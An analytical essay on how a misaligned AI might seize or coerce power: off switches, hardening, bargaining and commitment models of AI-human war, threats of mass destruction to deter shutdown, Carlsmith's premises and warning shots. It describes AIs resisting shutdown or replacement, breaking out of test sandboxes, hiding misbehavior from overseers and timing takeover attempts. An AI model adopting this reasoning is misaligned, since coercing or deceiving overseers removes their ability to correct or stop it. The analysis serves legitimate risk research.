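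The collapse of resistance would have to last only until the AI had secured its position, so a civilisation that could rebuild in 50 years might still have lost. This makes RAND's conclusion about nuclear war much less reassuring. A war that left hundreds of millions of survivors would fall far short of extinction, but the survivors would be unable to search the world's computers for the AI. The AI might also be unable to take advantage of their weakness if it relied on the same power stations and factories as they did.

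### What current systems can do

Nobody can safely test whether an AI could cause destruction on this scale, so developers test for narrower abilities and set thresholds that require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic updated CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, during 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model doesn't reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the evidence. Teams of specialists used the model on demanding research tasks, and 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how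 original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have put it above. This is a serious problem for a measure that rises a little with each model, because the change may never look dramatic in any single release.

The most direct evidence about beginners is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It compared laboratory novices who had AI help with novices who had none. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. That difference is too small to show that AI made novices worse, but the result suggests that AI didn't turn many of them into competent laboratory workers. The models dated from mid-2025, however, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

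The evidence on cyberattacks is more worrying. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for abilities such as finding and exploiting serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The designation is a judgement about what a model can do to computers, but how long an attack would cut off a country's electricity also depends on spare parts, manual controls and repair crews.

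### Helping a person and acting alone

A person who asks an AI for help already has a body, a bank account and perhaps a laboratory, so the AI needs to supply only what that person lacks. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the result as depending on the user's ability, the AI's ability and any outside access they have. An AI that simply follows instructions can be dangerous in this way if the instructions are harmful. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

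An AI acting alone would have to choose a harmful goal itself and keep working towards it without instructions. It would also need robots or people to do the physical work, and the people might refuse or report it.

Tests of one case may therefore understate or overstate the danger in the other. Hong's novices may have lacked manual skill that no chatbot could provide, whereas an AI with money could hire people who had it. But the specialists who worked with Mythos 5.2 could correct its poor judgement, and an AI working alone would act on its mistakes. The two cases differ less for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no human accomplice, so OpenAI's cyber finding is probably better evidence about rogue AI than the biology results are.

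Whether an AI would act this way is a separate question from whether it could. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, where most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

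Stopping a malicious customer and stopping a misaligned AI also require different safeguards. Anthropic's filters block most biology research requests to Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, and can stop a malicious customer when they are on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors during an 11-month lapse. Even a filter that never lapsed would offer less protection against a misaligned AI running on the developer's own machines, because the AI wouldn't need to ask anyone for instructions.

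### Defences that don't depend on finding the AI

People could also limit the damage an attack would do, whether a human or an AI was behind it. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent heat-trapping chemicals and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would be useful even if no AI ever went wrong, so they are easier to justify to people who doubt that AI poses this threat.

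Hardened infrastructure matters most for keeping resistance organised. A grid that operators can run by hand, a hospital that can work from paper records and a government radio network that doesn't use the internet would each preserve some ability to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that backups must not share the weakness that caused the original failure. Two telephone networks offer little extra safety if both rely on the same power station or run the same faulty software.

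Disease surveillance gives people more time to respond to an outbreak. If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier would catch it when it was about 25 times smaller. Health authorities can then trace contacts and develop treatments, and remote communities can isolate themselves before the disease arrives. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which followed another RAND exercise, proposed better biological surveillance and early warning, along with monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. But isolation would help people survive more than it would help them resist. A thousand isolated villages would make extinction very unlikely, but their residents would find it hard to run a power grid or send engineers to a data centre.

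Human command of nuclear weapons is meant to ensure that no AI can launch them by itself. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Human control removes the most direct danger, but a person with launch authority may still act on false information. RAND considered both dangers, as well as governments deliberately giving AI a role in nuclear decisions. *Military artificial intelligence*, a book chapter on global catastrophic risk, identifies six ways that AI in, around or against nuclear command systems could make escalation more likely. A human in the chain helps only if they have time to check a warning against information that the AI can't falsify.

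Some of these defences prevent catastrophes, while others help people come through them. Sienicki and Sienicki show how the two combine. Let *p* be the probability of an AI catastrophe, and *Q* the probability that people then avoid extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. The risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is

*p* × (1 − *Q*).

With *p* at 10% and *Q* at 95%, the risk is 0.5%. Suppose better defences halve *p*, mostly by stopping the milder catastrophes. *Q* might then fall to 92%, because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average, but the risk would still drop to 0.4%. A country that judged its defences only by how well it could recover from a disaster would wrongly conclude that the improvements had increased the risk. The formula leaves out gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a catastrophe.

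### Can hardening work against a superintelligence?

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue against the fatalistic view, which they find in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no tools could reliably prevent disaster from superintelligence. They point out that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It couldn't send a signal through a cable that isn't there, and breaking a strong enough code would take it longer than the universe has existed.

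A superintelligent AI wouldn't be omnipotent, but an attacker rarely has to break the strongest part of a system. Somebody holds the key to the code, and an AI might deceive that person or find a flaw in the equipment that stores the key. Defenders can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action, although a forged order that fooled one of them might fool them all. The best rule for an off switch is the opposite, that any one person can use it.

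*Option control*, an essay on AI takeover, examines the more pessimistic hypothesis that only another superintelligent AI could prevent a superintelligent AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In that case, the defending AIs might themselves coordinate to take over. If the hypothesis is true, hardening could only slow an attack. It might still be worth doing, because most of the rogue AIs people could plausibly face in the next few years would be far weaker than a superintelligence.

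Software gives an early indication of how this contest might go. Mozilla has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser. According to a Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security, each round left fewer and subtler bugs, but Mythos 5.2 still found them at roughly twice its predecessor's rate. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Defenders with the best model can therefore fix many flaws before anyone exploits them, but defenders with the second-best may leave some open to a stronger attacker. A browser might eventually run out of serious flaws, but an electricity grid is harder to secure because its operators can't replace decades-old equipment with a software update.

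## What could an AI gain by threatening destruction?

An AI that could cause mass destruction might gain more by threatening it than by carrying it out. Coercion, which means obtaining compliance by threatening harm, can protect an AI even when every off switch works. Operators may decide not to shut the AI down if they believe the AI would kill millions of people first.

A threat changes the arithmetic of an emergency shutdown. Even if the shutdown is sure to work, officials have to weigh its harm, *C*, against *p* × *L*, the probability of a catastrophe times its harm. Suppose the AI threatens to respond to a shutdown with harm *R*, and officials think there is a probability *r* that it would manage to do so. They should then shut it down only if

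*p* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *R*.

Officials might think there is a 50% risk that an AI will cause a catastrophe, while the AI threatens to do equal harm if they act against it. If they think there is a 50% chance that it would carry out the threat, that is enough to stop them from acting, even if the AI is bluffing.

### Enough power to destroy but not to rule

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would give an AI complete control of the world, from a major strategic advantage, which would be enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

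EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction, perhaps because a ruler would also have to be safe from every existing or future attack. North Korea's nuclear weapons help it deter much stronger countries, but nobody thinks it could govern them. An AI could also have a major advantage without being a superintelligence. Sotala points out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal.

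Sotala explains why a misaligned AI might act before it was sure to win, although many takeover scenarios assume it would wait. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking control now and would have a 60% chance after another year of preparation, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will act first and ruin its plans. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. A misaligned AI might also want much less than control of the world, such as enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs.

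People could therefore face an AI that would probably lose a war against them but could kill a great many of them in the process. Even if people won, the damage to their institutions could make the next misaligned AI harder to control. Instead of fighting a war it expects to lose, such an AI could threaten people and ask them to leave it alone.

### Why people might give in

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI able to kill most people would be in a similar position to a nuclear superpower (Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*). Governments negotiate with such a power very differently from how they treat a criminal, he said, so they would hesitate to destroy the AI's server farms. He thought the threat could hold off many countermeasures while the AI built robots and factories that could run without people, but that the threat alone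 wouldn't give it control of the world.

Patel objected that governments would foresee losing all power to the AI and would rather lose most of their population. Shulman replied that leaders would compare certain death now with an uncertain future. They might hope to catch up with the AI later, and its promises to treat people well might be true.

Shulman added that an AI could make surrender more attractive. It could spare those who gave in, threaten individual leaders as well as whole countries, and offer technology to countries that had fallen behind in AI. Governments that distrusted one another might each accept for fear that a rival would accept first. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. He may be right, but an AI could ask for something that sounds more modest, such as six months without interference in a few data centres.

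No government has yet had to respond to an AI threatening mass destruction, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that these weapons are useful for deterring attacks but rarely help a country force others to hand things over. If the same is true for AI, threats would be more likely to help it prevent a shutdown than gain territory or factories. Preventing a shutdown would still help it a great deal if its position was improving over time.

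### Why not make a deal?

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon used this idea in 1995 to ask why wars happen. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the resulting bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power.

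Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war destroys a share *d* of the resources. If the AI would win with probability *p*, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and people can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Together these come to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal leaves an extra *d* to share. With even odds and a war that destroys 20% of the resources, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

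The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about the AI's chance of winning. If the AI thinks its chance is 70%, it will demand at least 0.56. If people think its chance is 40%, they will concede at most 0.52, so no division satisfies both. There is no deal if the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which here is 25 percentage points.

Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree widely about an AI's chances in a war. A score on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence of those chances, and there has been no earlier war between AI and humanity to learn from. AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and they may analyse the same evidence very differently from people. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they assume that AI will always be docile. Each side would have reasons to bluff, which works better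 when the truth is hard to check.

The capacity for mass destruction ought to make this kind of war less likely. If a war would destroy half of everything, the gap between the two estimates would have to exceed 100 percentage points to rule out a deal, which is impossible. Nuclear deterrence is reassuring for this reason, but it works only if both sides would suffer from the destruction and believe it would happen. People may doubt that the AI can carry out its threat, and the AI may be unable to prove that it can without showing them how to stop it. The AI may also expect to suffer much less than people would.

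### When nobody can trust next year's promise

Two sides that agree about everything can still go to war if one of them is getting stronger. The side that expects to be weaker next year may prefer to fight this year, because it can't trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance has changed. This is called a commitment problem. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 before its rival could grow stronger. He thinks the problem would be unusually severe with AI, because AI may improve in sudden jumps or speed up its own development.

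Suppose the resources in dispute are worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. Humans would win a war now with a probability of 0.7, but next year their chance would be only 0.1. A war costs each side 10 and settles who gets the resources in both years. Fighting now is therefore worth

0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130

to humans. If they keep the peace, they can have at most 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it would accept no less than 80, and humans would keep at most 20. Peace is worth at most 120 to them, so they fight.

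The AI can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from a war now, so both sides would be better off than if they fought if humans got 140 over the two years and the AI got 60. But humans can have at most 100 this year, so the AI would have to leave them 40 next year, when it could get 80 for itself by fighting. Humans therefore have no reason to believe a promise to leave them that much.

Now suppose the AI gains the capacity for mass destruction, which raises humans' cost of war from 10 to 60. Their chance of winning is the same as before, but fighting is now worth only 140 − 60 = 80. Peace is worth 100 even if they keep nothing next year, so they do better to yield. Without hurting anyone, the AI could also take almost 20 of this year's resources and finish with nearly 120, instead of the 50 it could expect from a war.

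| Humans' cost of war | Value to humans of fighting now | Their best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | Fight, because peace is worth at most 120 |
| 30 | 110 | Yield only if they expect to keep at least 10 next year |
| 60 | 80 | Yield, even if they keep nothing next year |

The threat prevents the war only by making it too dangerous for humans to act on their distrust of the AI, and it doesn't make the AI any more trustworthy.

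The result depends heavily on how much humans would be giving up. If ten years were at stake and yielding meant losing all but the first, fighting would be worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 60 = 640, compared with 100 for yielding. The AI would have to threaten harm worth more than 600 to change their minds. This supports Patel's objection, because a threat that wins a small concession may be far too weak to win a surrender. An AI could get around this by asking for a little at a time, and each concession might leave humans less able to refuse the next. Humans who foresaw this would do better to refuse early, but they might see the first small concession as a minor sacrifice to avoid a disaster.

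The speed of the change matters too. Suppose that in the original example, humans' chance of winning next year fell only to 0.3. The AI could then expect 60 from a war next year, so humans could keep up to 40. Peace would be worth up to 140 to humans, more than the 130 they could expect from fighting. This is why limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, as Goldstein recommends, could help even if AI eventually became just as powerful.

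Some bargains are hard to strike because they would change the balance of power. Goldstein gives off switches as an example. An AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute, so it might refuse even if people offered a lot in return. People would face the same problem in letting an AI improve itself, since even limited permission would make it somewhat stronger.

### Keeping a war limited

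Countries at war often hold back, for example by sparing cities, staying on one side of a river or leaving their nuclear weapons unused. Goldstein compares the choice between limited and total war to a coordination game. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. A side that fights without limits while the other holds back gets 0.3 and leaves the other with nothing. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

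The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can reach this kind of understanding without talking if there is an obvious place to stop, which he called a focal point. Rivers and national borders work well, as does the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein notes that such limits usually work best when each side has something similar to lose. An agreement to spare each other's cities would mean little to an AI that has none. It may not have civilians either, and its data centres may be in human cities, where people couldn't bomb them without killing other people.

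This imbalance favours the AI in a contest of threats, because people have far more that it can threaten. Goldstein considers a remedy based on an idea of the physicist Leo Szilard, which is to publish a list that pairs each human city with a computer cluster that people would destroy if the AI destroyed the city. He also suggests creating a state for AI systems in a place such as Antarctica, so that any war could focus on its borders. This seems risky. A state with its own power plants and factories would be easier to threaten, but it would also bring AI closer to surviving without people, which could make the AI's threats more credible. Better measurement of what AI systems can do would reduce the danger of miscalculation without this drawback.

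### What could an AI credibly threaten?

A threat is credible if its target believes that the one making it is able and willing to carry it out. For an AI, this depends largely on whether it has the capacity for mass destruction and whether it could keep running without people.

| | Needs people to keep running | Self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| No capacity for mass destruction | It can threaten to stop working, reveal secrets or damage particular systems | It can also threaten to stop cooperating for good, because it can outlast any boycott |
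| Capacity for mass destruction | It can threaten large but limited harm, as long as it spares what it depends on | It can threaten anything up to killing everyone, because it would survive |

People can refuse to give in to threats from an AI in the top row without risking a global disaster. The difficult case is an AI that could cause mass destruction but still needs people. Its threat to kill everyone looks empty, because carrying it out would destroy the AI too.

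A threat of limited harm doesn't have this weakness. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers could threaten a city of a million people without endangering its own supplies, as long as it didn't rely on that city. It could threaten a single president at even less risk to itself. Its dependence on people therefore gives most individuals little protection from coercion, even though it makes extinction a poor threat.

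Even the threat to kill everyone might not be completely empty. If people were about to delete every copy of an AI, it would have nothing to lose by carrying out the threat, though it would gain nothing either unless it wanted revenge or its goal favoured a world without people. But it might have arranged a response in advance that it couldn't cancel. Nuclear states have a similar problem, since retaliating after their own destruction would achieve nothing, yet their enemies don't count on them to hold back. Schelling described how a state can threaten something it would never choose to do, by taking steps that might lead to it by accident. An AI could do the same with limited attacks that might escalate beyond anyone's control.

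Officials might therefore take such a threat seriously even if they thought it unlikely, because *r* × *R* can be large when *R* is the death of everyone.

An AI's threats become more credible as companies automate the mines, factories and power plants it relies on, even if its weapons stay the same. Shulman warned in the interview with Patel that mutual destruction may not deter an AI that has surviving copies and the equipment to rebuild industry. He thought its dependence on global supply chains would constrain an AI that revealed itself early.

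### What could people threaten in return?

People can threaten to shut an AI down or take away its computers, but this deters it only if behaving well would make these outcomes less likely. Suppose people would certainly shut down an AI that misbehaved. If there were a 90% chance that they would shut it down even if it behaved well, good behaviour would gain it only a 10% chance of survival. If that chance were 10%, good behaviour would gain it a 90% chance of survival, and the threat would be much more powerful.

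Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law gives an AI a reason to resist people. The AI is its developer's property, and a developer whose system shares 40% of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80%. Because the AI has a reason to resist replacement, people have a stronger reason to shut it down quickly. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war.

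Salib and Goldstein think giving AI a right not to be shut down would fail, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AI became more capable. They propose instead the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People might, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each small trade like this would leave both sides better off, and many of them together could make peace worth more than victory. A single contract not to destroy each other couldn't be enforced, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose if it were sued.

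*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay on the proposal, objects that the initial model has only two players, a united humanity and a single AI, and that each can only attack or ignore the other. The model does leave a lot out. For example, one government could seize AI property against the wishes of all the others, and one AI could attack while the rest were trading.

Trade also protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because a very capable AI might still prefer to pay humans for simpler work and spend its own time on something more valuable. But Mohseni's result about mutual need suggests that the protection would weaken as AI became able to do without people, and an AI with property rights could buy the robots that make this possible. Salib and Goldstein argue that the incentives to keep trading make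 it less likely than it seems that AI would use its rights to gain power. Their proposal looks most useful as a way to give AI a stake in peace while it still needs people.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks what would restrain an AI that cared nothing for human welfare. In his first case, the AI wants zinc that people own, and it can buy or steal it. People will punish a theft only if doing so leaves them better off than putting up with the loss. If they would punish it harshly enough, even a misaligned AI does better to buy the zinc.

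The capacity for mass destruction can undo this. Suppose people lose 20 from a theft and 5 from punishing it, so they punish it. If the AI could retaliate, and the expected harm of retaliation was 30, they would lose 35 by punishing it and would do better to let the theft go. The AI could then steal freely even though people were still able to punish it, because doing so would be too dangerous.

Thompson goes on to consider an AI so strong that sanctions don't work at all, and finds three other things that might restrain it:

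- People could move their production to a rival AI that took less.
- An AI that expected to rule for a long time might tax people instead of taking everything, so that they kept producing.
- People could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on unless the AI paid them in advance.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI as well as people who can neither punish it nor escape. To see why patience matters, let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year after that, and *T* what it could collect every year in tax. Let *δ* be how much it values next year's income relative to this year's. It prefers taxing to plundering if

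*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI will tax people as long as it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that saw a 50% chance each year of losing power to a rival would value next year's income at no more than half of this year's, so it would plunder. The same risk leads Sotala's AIs to act early.

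The formula also assumes that people's work makes them worth keeping. If an AI could use their land and machines better than they could, *s* might be larger than *T*, and the AI would not prefer taxing however patient it was. That could easily be true of a self-sufficient AI. Thompson suggests that such an AI would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect, and that people could pay it to stop. But if it wanted nothing they had, it is hard to see what they could pay with.

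### Could an AI be beyond bargaining?

Threats work only on a target that has something to lose. Shulman pointed out that training constantly creates and deletes copies of an AI, so a system trained this way may not care much whether a particular copy survives. People would have to threaten its goal instead, for example by being able to destroy every copy and the equipment it needed to rebuild. That would be very difficult once it had spread around the world. An AI that cared only about the next few hours might not respond to a threat about next week. Nearly all humans want to live, which makes them easier to coerce than such AIs.

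A superintelligence might have no need to bargain. Goldstein excludes such systems from his analysis and compares a conflict with one to humans stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing. In his model, people can hold out for at most the share of resources that the AI couldn't expect to win by fighting. That share is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), where *p* is the AI's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of resources the war would destroy. If *p* is 99% and *d* is 1%, people could hold out for only about 2%. An AI that confident of winning might attack without warning instead of making threats.

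Coercion is therefore most likely from an AI strong enough to frighten people but not strong enough to be sure of beating them. Threats might hardly matter if AI passed through that stage in a few weeks, but they could be the main form of conflict if it took years. An AI that made a threat at that stage would also give up its best protection, because people would immediately know they had an enemy, even if they didn't yet know where it was running.

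## How much does the prospect of resistance lower the risk?

Off switches, refusals and counter-threats affect whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a bid for power. The overall risk also depends on whether anyone builds such an AI and whether it makes the attempt. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith separates these questions in an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070.

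### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
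| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total | 65% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
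| 6. The disempowerment destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He holds all these numbers lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

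Resistance matters most at premise 5. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is terrible but far short of disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks people might still contain the AI systems responsible after that much damage. The table shows how the total risk changes if only the probability of premise 5 changes.

| Probability of premise 5 | Total risk |
|---|---|
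| 20% (half of Carlsmith's figure) | 2.6% |
| 40% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% |
| 80% (double his figure) | 10.3% |
| 100% (nothing stops the AI) | 12.8% |

By Carlsmith's original figures, the chance that something stops the AI at this stage lowers the risk by three-fifths. Resistance accounts for only part of that reduction, because the AI systems might also have limited aims or get in one another's way.

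Premise 5 also averages over very different opponents. Suppose that AI systems strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage come in two kinds, weaker ones that would win 10% of the time and stronger ones that would win 90% of the time. If the average is 40%, then 37.5% of the systems are the stronger kind. If people became certain to defeat the weaker kind, premise 5 would fall only to about 34%, and the total would fall from 5.1% to 4.3%. The 10% and 90% are invented, but the example shows why better defences against an escaped program on rented servers might do little to reduce the risk of takeover.

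### Why the premises are not independent

Carlsmith's multiplication is valid even though the premises are connected, because each probability already assumes that the earlier premises are true. Such probabilities are hard to estimate, however. He warns that people may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

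A world that has suffered a trillion-dollar AI failure is probably one that ignored earlier warnings, which is a bad sign for how it will handle the next stage. Suppose there is an even chance that society is good or bad at responding to AI failures. In a good society, premise 4 has a probability of 40% and premise 5 of 10%. In a bad one, they have probabilities of 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 26%. But the true chance that both happen is

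(0.4 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ÷ 2 = 33.5%.

If Carlsmith had overlooked a connection this strong, his total should have been about 6.6% instead of 5.1%. Overlooking other connections would also make the total too low. If nobody knows how to align powerful AI, failures are more likely, and the AI systems that people use for defence are less trustworthy. Very fast progress also makes both premises more likely, because it leaves less time to respond.

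If strong defences deter AI systems that expect to lose, they make premise 4 less likely but premise 5 more likely, because the systems that still try will tend to have good reason to expect success.

Some readers think the structure of the argument makes the total risk estimate too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* says the argument should assess whether people will reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than whether they will avoid one. This is a good point about resistance in particular, because defeating one rogue AI doesn't stop anyone from building another. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought that 95% confidence in avoiding such a disaster was far too high. Carlsmith accepts that the catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, and says he would add a percentage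 point or two to his estimate for this.

### Four ways to survive

Simon Goldstein, who applied the bargaining model of war to AI, has also approached the question from the other side with two fellow philosophers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
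- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Only oversight relies directly on stopping AI that is already dangerous. A ban might also rely on this indirectly, because people may agree to one only after surviving a serious accident.

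Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of this for several imaginary people with different outlooks. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, within a few thousand years. It doesn't include an AI government that leaves people largely free in their personal lives, so it is narrower than disempowerment. The last column below shows the probability with oversight removed from their calculation.

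| Outlook | Chance that oversight works if the rest fail | Chance of destruction | Chance of destruction without oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |
| Believer in a ban | 10% | 47.9% | 53.2% |
| Believer in alignment | 40% | 21.6% | 36.0% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Oversight lowers the risk most for the believer in alignment, by about 14 percentage points. The strong optimist trusts oversight far more, but for them it lowers the risk by almost nothing because the other three ways have already removed nearly all of it.

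Cappelen and colleagues doubt the reliability of oversight. Every safety method depends on something that can fail, such as a human monitor, a piece of code or a switch, and small risks add up over time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000.

One answer is that AI could help make oversight more reliable. If the annual risk started at 0.1% and fell by a tenth every year, the total risk would never exceed about 1%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety and danger won't increase at the same pace, so there will be periods when existing safeguards can't control AI's new abilities. In a response to critics, they also doubt that people could deter AI vastly more powerful than themselves.

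These are strong reasons not to rely on oversight forever, but weaker reasons to dismiss it for the next few decades, which people could use to solve alignment or agree on a ban.

### Do people learn from small failures?

People could more easily use that time well if dangerous AI failed in small ways first. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to be easier to correct. He also expects them to be more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, because they are worse at predicting when they will be caught. These failures, which he calls warning shots, could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A frightening enough one might lead to a ban that seems impossible now. He notes that accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

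Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if people can't blame it on a detail that engineers could easily change. The largest accidents would be the most persuasive but are also the least likely. People can also tolerate a lot of harm from useful technology. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and cars kill more than a million, yet cars keep getting bigger.

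Others think people will have no chance to learn from the failure that matters, because it will be the first attempt by an AI strong enough to win. MIRI expects such an AI to hide its strength until then. Carlsmith, too, thinks warning shots could become rarer as AI gets better at predicting what people will notice, even if nobody has fixed its goals. For example, penalising an AI for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect.

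If a fix only taught the AI to hide its misbehavior, a fall in the number of incidents would still look like progress. Suppose people think this is as likely as the fix having worked. If the fix has worked, there is a 95% chance of a year without incidents. If the AI is hiding well, the chance is 90%, so a year without incidents should raise people's confidence in the fix only from 50% to 51%. If the AI hid badly and had only a 20% chance of getting through the year unnoticed, their confidence should rise to 83%. A year without incidents is therefore least informative about the most capable systems.

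The argument for a single decisive attempt depends on every misaligned AI waiting, but some might misjudge their chances or fear that a rival will act first. If 20 misaligned systems each had an independent 10% chance of acting too early, the chance of at least one doing so would be 88%. An early attempt would warn people about the others, though systems based on the same model would probably make the same choice.

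Even clear warnings are useful only if people have time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving no time for slow trial and error. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. But plenty of time may not be enough. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse.

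Small failures could also wear society down instead of helping it learn. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller harms weaken economies and political institutions until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned AI that had behaved well for years might turn on people once other systems had caused enough disruption.

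Both sides of this dispute could be right about different systems, since weak AI may fail openly while strong AI waits. Small failures would then still be valuable, but how valuable would depend on how people responded. Training away the observed behaviour would do little against an AI that waits. Restricting what every AI system can access, or slowing the development of stronger ones, could help even if the AI never showed signs of misalignment.

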